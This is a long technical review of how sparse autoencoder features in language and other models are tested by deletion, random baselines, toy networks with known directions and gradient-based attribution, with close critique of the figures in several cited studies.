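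Most of these effects are tiny. If nothing else changes, a drop of 0.0024 logits lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of one percent, while Llama's median drop of 0.37 lowers them by 31%. With dozens or hundreds of features per layer and controls that barely change, a very small shift is enough for statistical significance. At layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B, the average drop was 0.006 logits, and the test was still significant (corrected $p$ = 0.0003). Cho and colleagues call these features "causally necessary", but in most pairings the typical deletion hardly affects even the token chosen to show its effect.

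The effects also vary with the kind of word. The next table pools 26,594 features from all six models in the study.

| Kind of token | Features | Mean logit change | Moved by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

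More than half of the features are for content nouns, and deleting one of these lowers the token's odds by about 6% on average. Deleting a digit feature lowers them by 41% on average, but there are only 176 such features.

Cho and colleagues also report that 69.7% of the Llama-3.1-8B features moved their token's logit by more than 0.1. Much of the difference between this result and the pooled table comes from the model. Llama's average drop, with each layer's mean weighted by its number of features, is 0.75 logits, while no other pairing has a median above 0.03. Llama's 2,872 features are about a tenth of the pool. If the omitted categories resemble the listed ones, Llama could account for about half of all the changes above 0.1, and only about one in twelve of the other features would have moved their token's logit that much.

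The averages are harder to reconcile, because the five listed categories add up to a drop of about 1,420 logits across all models, while the Llama features alone add up to about 2,145. Either many of the large Llama effects belong to the categories that the table omits, which cover 31% of features, or the two analyses used different sets of features. The second explanation is possible because the feature counts for the separate pairings add up to about 23,000, not 26,594. Either way, the 69.7% figure comes from one unusual pairing and shouldn't be taken as typical.

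### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, deleting a feature in a late layer lowers the target's logit much more than deleting one in an early layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the average drop grew from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last quarter with GemmaScope, and from 0.006 to 0.182 with BatchTopK. A late feature has few layers after it, so most of its effect on the output is direct. Residual stream activations also tend to be larger in later layers, so deleting a late feature is often a bigger edit.

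Deleting early features had more effect on the layers between the deletion and the output. Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens at every later layer and added up how far the target token moved. The total was 4 to 16 times as large for features in the first quarter of the layers as for those in the last. They conclude that the damage from early deletions spreads through the network, while late features shape the output directly. This is a reasonable description of how a transformer works, but the totals only weakly support it. In a model with 26 layers, a feature in the first quarter has roughly seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, so the total would be larger even if the disturbance at each layer were the same.

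Llama doesn't follow the trend with depth that Cho and colleagues report. Its average drop peaks at 1.83 logits in layer 1 and falls to 0.11 in layer 30. The drop averages about 0.80 over the first eight layers and about 0.39 over the last eight. The trend is therefore a finding about Gemma models, and it may depend on Gemma's use of the same matrix to embed and score tokens.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how changing one feature affects the next layer in small Pythia models. In 74 to 89% of cases, setting a feature to zero changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected. Even reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

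These figures depend on the autoencoder as much as on the model. The autoencoders keep the 16 or 32 highest-scoring features out of 32,768, and the best feature left out usually falls just below the cutoff. A slight increase in its score can lift it over the cutoff, and its activation then jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value. When the selection changed, features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. In an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%. When Li decoded the entries to and exits from the selection back into the model's activity, they implied a larger change than the model had undergone. Counting how many later features respond to a deletion can therefore exaggerate how much it disturbs the model.

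### Anchoring, recovery and the choice of autoencoder

Cho and colleagues say, based on two further measures, that autoencoder families give different causal pictures. The first measure is anchoring. A layer anchors a later one if deleting its single-token features changes the target token's logit-lens score at the later layer significantly more than deleting controls does. With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, 92 to 100% of layers anchored at least one later layer. With LlamaScope, 31% of layers did in Llama and 34% in DeepSeek-R1-8B.

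The second measure, recovery, is the share of features whose target token's rank at most doubles. For GemmaScope, it was 62 to 71% on the two Gemma-2 models but 91% on Gemma-3-1B. It was 68% for BatchTopK and 96 to 98% for LlamaScope.

The name "recovery" is misleading because the rank is read at the layer of the deletion, before later layers can respond. A high value can only reflect what the edited vector still contains, which might be other features that promote the token or part of the deleted feature left in the SAE error. The value might also be high because the token ranked poorly to begin with. If the lens ranks a token 40,000th before the deletion, the token counts as recovered unless it falls below 80,000th.

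That last possibility matters for the comparison between families. A direction that matches a token's embedding gives the token a high score under the lens in Gemma, but not necessarily in Llama. Every LlamaScope result comes from Llama-3.1-8B or DeepSeek-R1-8B, and none of the GemmaScope or BatchTopK results do. The experiments therefore compare different models, although the paper's abstract describes the contrast with LlamaScope as one between autoencoders for the same base model. Sample size is also a problem for the contrast in anchoring. Llama has about 250 to 330 single-token features in each of its first six layers and fewer than 65 in most later ones. Its anchoring appears mostly in the first ten layers, where a test is most likely to detect an effect.

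The comparisons within Gemma are better evidence. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which GemmaScope and BatchTopK both had a feature for the same token at the same layer of the same model. The BatchTopK features disturbed later layers nearly twice as much on average and had a slightly larger effect on the token's rank, but the two families' recovery rates were about equal. Some pairs differed widely. At layer 22, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. The two families agreed on the number of anchored layers, to within two, in 93% of pairs for mathematical and programming tokens and 29% of pairs for function words.

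Another comparison varied only how many features the autoencoder could use per token. With TopK autoencoders of equal width for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average logit drop was 0.152 when 25 features could be active, 0.094 with 50, 0.060 with 75 and 0.036 with 100. When more features together represent a token, deleting one removes less of the representation.

The choice of measure can reverse the result here too. In the same layer, deleting a feature from autoencoders with JumpReLU, which keeps every activation above a learned threshold, lowered the logit by about 0.04 on average, compared with 0.152 for the tightest TopK autoencoder. But in 142 pairs matched by token, deleting JumpReLU features moved the token's rank by an average of 311 places, against 200 for TopK. Cho and colleagues use the rank result to argue that the activation rule alone can't explain why BatchTopK features had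 larger effects than GemmaScope's, but that would be harder to argue from the logit drops.

### Cells and aircraft

Sparse autoencoders also work on models that don't process language, and two deletion experiments on such models gave very different impressions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer, a transformer that represents a cell as a sequence of genes ordered by activity. Kendiukhov labelled features by checking whether the 20 genes that activate them most belong to known biological pathways. Kendiukhov set 50 well-labelled features at layer 11 to zero, one at a time, in 200 cells and compared the change in logits at genes that matched the feature's label with the change at all other genes.

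Deleting a feature changed the logits of matching genes by an average of −0.116 and those of other genes by −0.005, a ratio of 23. The median feature's ratio was only 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had ratios above 2. Deleting one feature, for the mitotic spindle, lowered the logits of its genes by 2.8, which accounts for about half of the average for matching genes. The average for other genes is close to zero partly because increases and decreases cancel, which inflates any ratio that divides by it. Deleting one of the ten features with the highest ratios raised the logits of its own genes.

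Some specificity was likely because the labels come from the genes that activate a feature most. The feature is therefore probably more active at matching genes, so deleting it there is a larger edit. At genes where the feature is inactive, deletion can act only indirectly, through attention. Kendiukhov repeated the test on a second model, scGPT, and found a median ratio of 0.98, with none of the 50 features above 2. The original expression levels were unavailable for that run, so every gene had the same placeholder value, which Kendiukhov thinks weakened the result.

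In a follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested all 4,065 regularly active features at layer 5 of Geneformer rather than choosing some by their labels. Kendiukhov deleted the features one at a time and counted how many features at three later layers changed consistently. The median was 284 per deletion, and only eight deletions changed none. The total fell with distance, from about 695,000 changes at layer 6 to 256,000 at layer 17. These autoencoders also use TopK, so Li's caution about counting changed features applies.

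Deleting a feature affected about the same number of later features whether or not it had a biological label. Kendiukhov stresses that 8 of the 20 features with the widest reach had no label, but that is 40%, slightly below the 46% of all the features that had none.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) used an image classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92% accuracy. The classifier's last layer of features covers the image with a 7 by 7 grid. Sharma picked eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 image patches that activated each one most.

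| Intervention | Drop in correct class's logit | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Delete the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Blur the matching patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Blurring the parts of the image that the features pointed to did far more damage than blurring random parts, so the classifier relied on those parts. Deleting the features did almost nothing. The two interventions aren't equivalent, because blurring a region also removes everything else that it shows. Even so, later feature layers can't have compensated for the deletions, because only an average over the grid and the final classifier come after these features. The evidence for each class must already have been spread over many features, perhaps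 because Sharma's autoencoder had a mild sparsity penalty and reproduced 99.8% of the variance.

Even an exact measurement of a single deletion doesn't give the feature's share of the result. Suppose either of two features is enough to raise a logit by 2. Deleting one changes nothing, although deleting both would lower the logit by 2. If the model instead needs both features, deleting either one lowers the logit by 2, and adding up the separate effects gives 4, twice what the pair contributes. A clear drop, compared with controls that are active at the same positions, shows that the model was using the feature on those texts, given everything else that was present. The absence of a drop doesn't show that the model ignores the information.

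### What to put in the feature's place

Deleting a feature means replacing its value with another, and the replacement can itself affect the result. This problem is best known from attention heads and other large components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual argument against using zero, which is that setting even an irrelevant component's output to zero can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. In the paper's experiments, using zero-ablation to find the parts of a model needed for a task required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

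*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates the damage caused by losing a component's information from the damage caused by the value that replaces it. It replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. No constant carries information about the input, so any extra loss from using zero or the mean comes from the replacement value disrupting later layers. If zero raises the loss by 0.5 and the best constant raises it by 0.2, the other 0.3 comes from the choice of zero.

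In a May 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, setting an attention head's output to zero and replacing it with its mean gave conflicting results. An independent researcher found a feature at layer 12 that is active when a token appears for the second time, and used 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing a repeated token, to test which attention head in that layer drives it. Setting head 3 to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean over the same sequences (mean-ablation) raised the activation by 7%. Under mean-ablation, no head changed the feature's activation by more than about 14%. The two methods gave similar results for a different feature, associated with repeated phrasing, which fell by about 30% under both when the researcher removed head 6.

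Head 3 may still help activate the feature, as zero-ablation suggested. Every test sequence contained a repetition, so if head 3 signals repetitions in much the same way each time, its mean output contains that signal and mean-ablation leaves it in place. Zero-ablation removes the signal but may also disrupt the model. Taking the mean over text without repetitions would help to show which of these caused the effect of zero-ablation. The result also comes from one layer of one model, and it concerns what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the output.

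Mean-ablation suits features less well than attention heads, partly because it also edits positions where the feature is inactive. In the version that Guo and colleagues write out, it adds the feature's direction, scaled by the feature's average activation, at each of those positions. If a feature has an activation of 5 at one position in a ten-position passage and 0 at the other nine, its mean is 0.5. Mean-ablation then removes 4.5 units at the active position and adds 0.5 at each of the others. This spreads the feature evenly over the passage, at a low strength that it may never have in ordinary text. Zero-ablation changes only the active position, setting the activation to 0 there as it is everywhere else.

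## Tests with known answers and random controls

Nobody knows which directions a language model uses, so the deletion experiments above could not compare features with a known answer. In a toy model, researchers can read the directions from the weights or choose them in advance. They can then check whether a feature that points in the right direction is also active at the right time and has the right effect. For real models, they can train autoencoders with some weights left random, which shows how much of a good score does not depend on learned features.

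### A network with known directions

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit by the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, uses a tiny network that squeezes a list $u$ of 32 input numbers into a vector $h$ of 8 and then tries to restore them:

$$h = Wu, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each input is zero 95% of the time, and errors on later inputs count for less in training. The trained network represents the 22 most important inputs but not the other 10. Column $i$ of $W$ is the true direction of input $i$.

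Bal then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 features on $h$. For each of the 22 inputs, Bal picked the feature whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine similarity with the input's direction, and counted the input as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90. Most evaluations with known directions measure only this kind of recovery.

The audit then tested the matched feature by deletion and by steering. For deletion, Bal presented samples in which only input $i$ was active, set the matched feature to zero, and ran the decoded vector through the toy network's output stage. The ablation specificity is the drop in output $i$ divided by the average absolute change in the other outputs. For example, if output $i$ falls by 0.5 and the others change by 0.004 on average, the ratio is 125. For steering, Bal switched input $i$ off, forced the matched feature on, and calculated the same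 kind of ratio for the rise in output $i$.

Bal compared strong autoencoder settings, with 4 features active at a time, to deliberately weak ones, with 13. The weak settings recovered only 11% of the inputs on average, although their squared error in reconstructing $h$ was about a thirtieth as large. Bal later repeated the audit with a deterministic program, which gives identical results each time it runs on the same system.

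| | Strong, first run | Strong, re-run | Weak, first run | Weak, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 133.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 149.9 | 37.7 | 21.4 | 16.9 |
| Matched feature never active | 2 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of the 18 recovered |

In the first run, 17 of the weak autoencoder's 22 matched features (77%) were inert. They were never active in 500 samples containing their input, so deleting them changed nothing. The paper's abstract wrongly describes these as 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 cosine threshold. With 11% recovery, only two or three matches would have passed, and the text mentions just one inert match above the threshold, at a cosine of 0.92.

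The re-run used the same settings but produced different weights, and the weak autoencoder now recovered 18 inputs. Even if the four matches below the threshold were also inert, the total number of inert matches would be 7, not 17. The high failure rate therefore came from one trained autoencoder, not from the settings. The strong autoencoder again had two inert matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, so a nearly perfect match in direction doesn't guarantee that the feature ever responds.

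Cosine is still informative. Across both autoencoders in the first run, its correlation with the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.657, though part of this may reflect that one autoencoder was better on both measures. In the re-run, the correlation was 0.859 for the strong autoencoder (21 pairs, 95% interval roughly 0.68 to 0.94) and 0.471 for the weak one (18 pairs, roughly 0.00 to 0.77). Bal's conclusion that cosine is least reliable for the autoencoders that most need checking may be right, but these intervals are wide and overlap. Both correlations also exclude features that were never active, which are the worst failures of the cosine test.

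### Two inputs on one line

The toy network can represent two inputs that rarely occur together as opposite directions in its vector space. The directions of inputs 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and feature 78 of the strong autoencoder was the best match for both. It was active on every sample with input 1, where its ablation specificity was 535, but never with input 8, because the encoder turns negative values into zero. Pairs like this accounted for every inert match above the threshold in the re-run.

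Feature 78 matters a great deal for input 1, so it isn't inert in general. The matching rule wrongly matches it to input 8 as well, because an absolute cosine ignores the sign. A rule that keeps only the best absolute match could also miss a second feature that points towards input 8 with a slightly lower cosine. Much of the apparent inertness here may therefore come from the matching rule rather than the autoencoder.

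Ignoring the sign also caused an error in Bal's first steering code, which always pushed a feature in the positive direction. In a test case, the matched feature had a weight of −0.82 on its target output. Pushing the feature up by 1 lowered the output's value before the ReLU by 0.82. The ReLU turned the negative result into zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero, even though pushing the feature by −1 would have raised the output by 0.82. A language model's logits can be negative, so the same mistake there would more likely show up as an effect in the wrong direction.

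With the sign corrected, pushing feature 78 in the negative direction raised output 8 with a specificity of 310, even though deleting the feature had no effect on that output. Bal describes such features as unmonitorable yet steerable. But the autoencoder never produces a negative activation, so this experiment shows that the direction can affect the output without showing how much the feature contributes in normal use.

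### Features that follow grammar without affecting it

The toy network's only task is to reconstruct its inputs, so every input it represents matters to its output. It therefore can't be used to test whether a model might represent something without using it. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, looked for such cases in small transformers that predict the next token. They trained two-layer models on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English, all generated by known grammars. Over 99% of the models' output was valid.

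TopK autoencoders trained on the first layer's output had features that closely followed the grammar. One feature was active exactly when an arithmetic sequence needed one more expression to be complete. Menon and colleagues gave the model four unfinished sequences, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and clamped this feature at its largest observed value, at the negative of that value, and at zero. The model completed all four sequences correctly at each setting. Clamping a feature for adjectives at a range of values also had almost no effect on the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in the generated English.

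Menon and colleagues ran the second layer on the SAE's reconstruction alone, so the lost information can't have survived in the SAE error. Other features must have carried enough information for the model to compute how many expressions were missing. The experiment shows that this feature wasn't needed, but the model may still have used the count.

Menon and colleagues proposed to add a "causal" term to the autoencoder's training loss. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the lists of feature activations at two tokens, and let $g$ be the function that decodes such a list and runs the rest of the model to get logits. The term is

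$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \big\lVert\, g\big(\lambda f_1 + (1-\lambda) f_2\big) - \big[\lambda\, g(f_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(f_2)\big] \big\rVert^2,$$

averaged over the logits, with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The second token is the one in the same sequence with the most similar activations. Training thus favours features for which a partial change in activation produces a proportional change in the logits.

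With this term, clamping the adjective feature shifted the output towards nouns, the only words that can follow an adjective in this grammar. But when the mix of words changed much, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply. The method found features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but not for nouns, pronouns, conjunctions, brackets or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues explain that what can follow an adjective is always the same, while what can follow a noun depends on its role in the sentence. The model needs attention to work out that role, and attention responds less linearly than the feed-forward layer.

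The term's name overstates what the formula requires. A feature that the rest of the model ignores would satisfy it, since the feature's effect is zero for any partial change. The term rewards linear effects rather than large ones, so it may help find features that are easy to control but still miss those that matter in more complicated ways.

### Supervised features as a standard

Researchers partly know how GPT-2 Small does one task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved and the three facts they rely on: which name appears once, which appears twice, and which comes first. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, 2025) used these facts to build features directly. For example, the vector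 for "Mary is the right answer" is the heads' average output on prompts where that is true, minus their average output on all prompts. They approximate any output of the heads as the overall average plus one vector for each of the three facts.

This supervised dictionary serves as a standard for sparse autoencoders on three tests. Let $a$ be the output of a group of heads, $\hat{a}$ its reconstruction, $\bar{a}$ its average, and $D(\cdot)$ the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one when the heads' output is replaced by the vector in brackets. This preference is a difference in logits, about 3.3 for the intact model. The first two tests are

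$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{D(\hat{a})}{D(a)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\big|D(\bar{a} + a - \hat{a}) - D(\bar{a})\big|}{\big|D(a) - D(\bar{a})\big|}.$$

Sufficiency measures how well the model does with the reconstruction alone. Necessity measures whether the leftover error is as useless to the model as the average. Suppose using the average lowers $D$ from 3.3 to 0.3, and adding the error to the average raises it to 0.9. The error restores 0.6 of the 3.0 lost, so necessity is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$.

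The third test, control, comes closest to testing single features. Makelov and colleagues tried to change one fact, such as the right name, by removing or adding at most two features total. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same token as when the heads' output came from a prompt where that fact was different. They also recorded how much of the original reconstruction the edit removed, because an edit that replaced all of it would succeed without separating that fact from the others.

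Standard autoencoders trained on the task's prompts did well on sufficiency and necessity but much worse than the supervised features on control. So a dictionary can keep all the information a task needs without putting each fact into one feature that can be swapped. TopK autoencoders came close to the supervised features on control, especially when Makelov and colleagues chose the features that brought the heads' output closest to its target. Choosing the features that best matched a label worked less well, so those features weren't always the best ones to edit.

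The conditions favoured the TopK autoencoders used for control, which were trained only on sentences of this kind and had three active features at a time, matching the three facts. Standard autoencoders trained on ordinary web text did worse on all three tests. Makelov and colleagues also tried an autoencoder whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. Its edits were significantly worse, so learning the directions mattered in this setting.

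### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made this kind of check their main experiment and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B normally and under three restrictions. The first froze the decoder directions at random values. The second let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or more. The third froze the encoder directions at random values, which largely fixes what activates each feature.

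They then scored all four on standard tests. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a language, where guessing gives 0.50. For causal editing, they trained a mask to choose which feature activations to copy from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes (Paris is now in Japan) and how often other facts stay the same (people in Paris still speak French). The table shows results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features.

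| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The restricted versions also had features that seemed easy to describe. GPT-4o-mini used each feature's description to predict which texts activate that feature. Its accuracy averaged 0.88 for the version with a nearly random decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained version. With a random encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7.

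No single random baseline matches the trained autoencoders on every test, although Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results as random baselines matching them. The probing figure in their abstract comes from the random decoder, and the editing figure comes from the nearly random one. The fully random decoder, the version comparable to Makelov and colleagues' control, did much worse at editing. Across all the models and layers, the fully trained version was significantly better in 20 of 30 editing comparisons and 21 of 30 probing comparisons, with only three training runs per version.

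The nearly random decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction of length one that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. A restricted feature could therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction. That is about 30 times the chance level, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a restricted direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true direction, but a feature can have some of the right effect without being that close. Their stricter limit of 0.95 provides better evidence. It still allows a perpendicular component of 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68.

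Random and trained autoencoders sometimes get similar editing scores only because neither edits much. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact but leaves all the others alone. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, one random version that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and the fully trained version scored 0.527. At layer 12 of Gemma, where trained features do work, the random decoder scored 0.55, which is closer to the score for changing nothing than to the trained version's 0.72.

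The editing test is also weak evidence about single features. Its mask can copy any number of features, and with 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, even random directions can combine to approximate a useful one. Makelov and colleagues allowed changes to only two features, which may be why random directions did so badly in their test.

### What a good score can show

The versions with a random or nearly random decoder can still get high description scores because their encoder is free to learn what should activate each feature. The description test checks only how well a description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, so a feature can pass regardless of what its decoder direction adds to the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomises the language model itself. In many settings, autoencoders trained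 on Pythia models with random weights had description scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on the trained models. A model with random weights hasn't learned to predict text, so a describable feature in it can't be evidence of a learned computation.

Probing has a similar weakness, because good probing accuracy doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary for Gemma-3-4B directly from the model's output matrix, with no further training. In the main comparison, this dictionary kept 92 to 100% of a trained autoencoder's above-chance accuracy. The dictionary isn't random, though, since the model learned its output matrix.

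Learned features clearly beat random ones on some tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a trained autoencoder did significantly better than a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, on tasks such as matching items in formal mathematics. This is good evidence that training improves what activates the features, but the tasks don't test how the features affect a model's output.

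Tests that delete features need checking against known answers as much as correlations do. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked common benchmarks on artificial data with known features, and included a perfect dictionary made from the true directions. One benchmark trains a classifier to rely on a misleading cue, deletes the features most associated with the cue, and measures how much of that reliance disappears. At the usual setting of 10 deletions, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 deletions, better dictionaries tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). A probing benchmark tracked true quality much better. The deletion benchmark changes a classifier's answers rather than the model's own predictions, so its failure doesn't discredit deletion in general.

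Korznikov and colleagues rightly describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". A good score supports a claim about learned features only to the extent that it exceeds a suitable random control's score, and the control must randomise the part the claim is about. For a claim about one feature's effect, the natural control is other features from the same dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, which studies a small network that forecasts stock-market volatility, proposes matched random features with confidence intervals for this purpose.

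### From toy models to language models

Toy results are most useful as counterexamples. One feature with a cosine of 0.9998 and no activation is enough to show that, in any model, a match in direction doesn't guarantee an effect. Toy results are less useful for estimating how often this happens. The number of inert matches in Bal's weak autoencoder fell from 17 to a handful when only the details of the computation changed, so there is little reason to expect any of the toy rates to hold for a language model.

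Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, with 83 concepts defined by handwritten prompts. The true directions are unknown for this model, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between the model's average activity on prompts with and without the concept, and lowered the passing threshold to a cosine of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matched features was never active. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, compared with more than 100 for the strong toy autoencoder. One feature was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal used only eight prompts with each concept and eight without it, so bad estimates of the directions could explain much of this.

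Rankings of autoencoders on artificial data may not carry over to real models either. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with every direction equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 but still explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK's recovery fell to 43%. On Gemma, the partly random versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of other designs, so its advantage on artificial data largely disappeared.

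More realistic artificial data may narrow the gap. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) add correlations and hierarchies among the true features. They report that the data reproduce several known problems of autoencoders for language models, including good reconstruction with poor features. But no later model layers process these data, so they can be used to test whether an autoencoder finds the right features but not whether a model uses them. Menon and colleagues used transformers that do have a later layer, and they expect the lack of causal effects to appear in larger models as well. Cho and colleagues found that deleting features in Gemma had tiny effects, which fits that expectation, although other features may have compensated.

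## Estimating a feature's effect with gradients

Deleting features one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each feature. A 100-token text with 300 active features per token could require 30,000 runs. Researchers who want to rank all of these features usually estimate their effects from a gradient, a method called attribution patching.

### One backward pass for every feature

Let $M(f_i)$ be the quantity of interest, such as a token's logit, as a function of feature $i$'s activation at one position. Everything else at that layer stays the same, and later layers respond as usual. Deleting the feature changes the quantity from $M(f_i)$ to $M(0)$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve $M$ with its tangent at the current activation:

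$$M(0) \approx M(f_i) + (0 - f_i)\,M'(f_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad M(f_i) - M(0) \approx f_i\,M'(f_i).$$

The estimated loss from deleting a feature is its activation times the gradient $M'(f_i)$. Since the feature adds $f_i\,d_i$ to the residual stream $x$, the chain rule gives $M'(f_i) = d_i \cdot \nabla_x M$. The gradient $\nabla_x M$ is the same for every feature at that position, so one backward pass is enough for the whole dictionary.

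In the earlier toy case, feature A had activation 1.6 and direction $(1,\ 0)$, and feature B had activation 1.8 and direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. If a logit's gradient at $x$ is $(0.5,\ 0.25)$, the estimated effect is $1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ for A and $1.8 \times (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.9$ for B. Unlike the logit lens, this gradient accounts for how later layers respond on the given text, though only to first order.

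For other interventions, the formula uses the change in activation instead of the activation itself. Replacing $f_i$ with $f_i'$, such as the feature's mean activation or its activation on another text, changes $M$ by about $(f_i' - f_i)\,M'(f_i)$. An attribution score therefore estimates the effect of one intervention and may be a poor estimate of another's.

A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution for every deletion on the 100-token text takes about as much as three forward passes, instead of 30,000. If the replacement values come from a second text, getting them takes one more forward pass.

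In 2024, Templeton and colleagues ranked features in Claude 3 Sonnet by how active they were, by their attribution, and by the effect of deleting them. Of the ten features with the largest effect when deleted, eight were among the ten with the highest attribution, but only three were among the ten most active. Lists of ten are too short to give a general rate, but the result was early evidence that the most active features, which are the easiest to notice, may not be the ones the output depends on.

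### Where the tangent misleads

Suppose a feature's activation is $z = 3$ and the output is $\min(z, 1)$, which rises with $z$ up to 1 and is flat after that. At $z = 3$ the gradient is zero, so attribution gives $3 \times 0 = 0$. But deleting the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. Attribution can also overestimate the effect. If the output is $\max(z - 2,\ 0)$, the gradient at $z = 3$ is 1 and attribution gives 3, but deletion lowers the output by only 1.

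Integrated gradients avoids both errors by averaging the gradient over the whole path from zero to the current activation:

$$M(f_i) - M(0) = \int_0^{f_i} M'(t)\,dt = f_i \times (\text{average gradient on the path}).$$

For $\min(z, 1)$, the gradient is 1 on the first third of the path and 0 on the rest. The average gradient is $1/3$, so the estimated effect is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, which equals the actual change in the function.

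In practice, researchers average the gradient over a few points. With ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 2.7, the gradient is 1 at four of them (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9), so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. More points improve the estimate but need more backward passes. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses ten points because plain attribution, though accurate for most features, underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

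Neither method avoids the problem of two features that can compensate for each other's deletion. Suppose $z$ is the sum of two features, each with an activation of 1.5. Attribution and integrated gradients both correctly give zero for one feature, since deleting it leaves the output at 1. If the path instead shrinks both features together, integrated gradients gives each one $1.5 \times 1/3 = 0.5$. These scores add up to the effect of deleting both features, but neither score estimates the effect of deleting just one.

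### Correcting the estimate

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied when attribution patching misses important neurons and parts of attention heads. One cause is the flat region in the example above, which occurs in attention when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one position. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after changing a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after that.

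Another cause is cancellation between a feature's direct effect and the response of later layers. In the earlier example, a feature added 1.5 to the logit of "Paris" directly and later layers took away 1.2, for a total effect of 0.3. If the gradient overestimates the later layers' response by a quarter, at 1.5, the estimated total is zero. AtP\* therefore averages the absolute values of estimates from separate backward passes, each of which blocks the gradient through a different layer. An exact cancellation is unlikely to survive this, but the method needs one backward pass for every layer in the model.

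The correction for attention applies to individual queries and keys, so it doesn't directly apply to a feature in the residual stream, which feeds into the queries and keys of many heads at once. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time works for any component.

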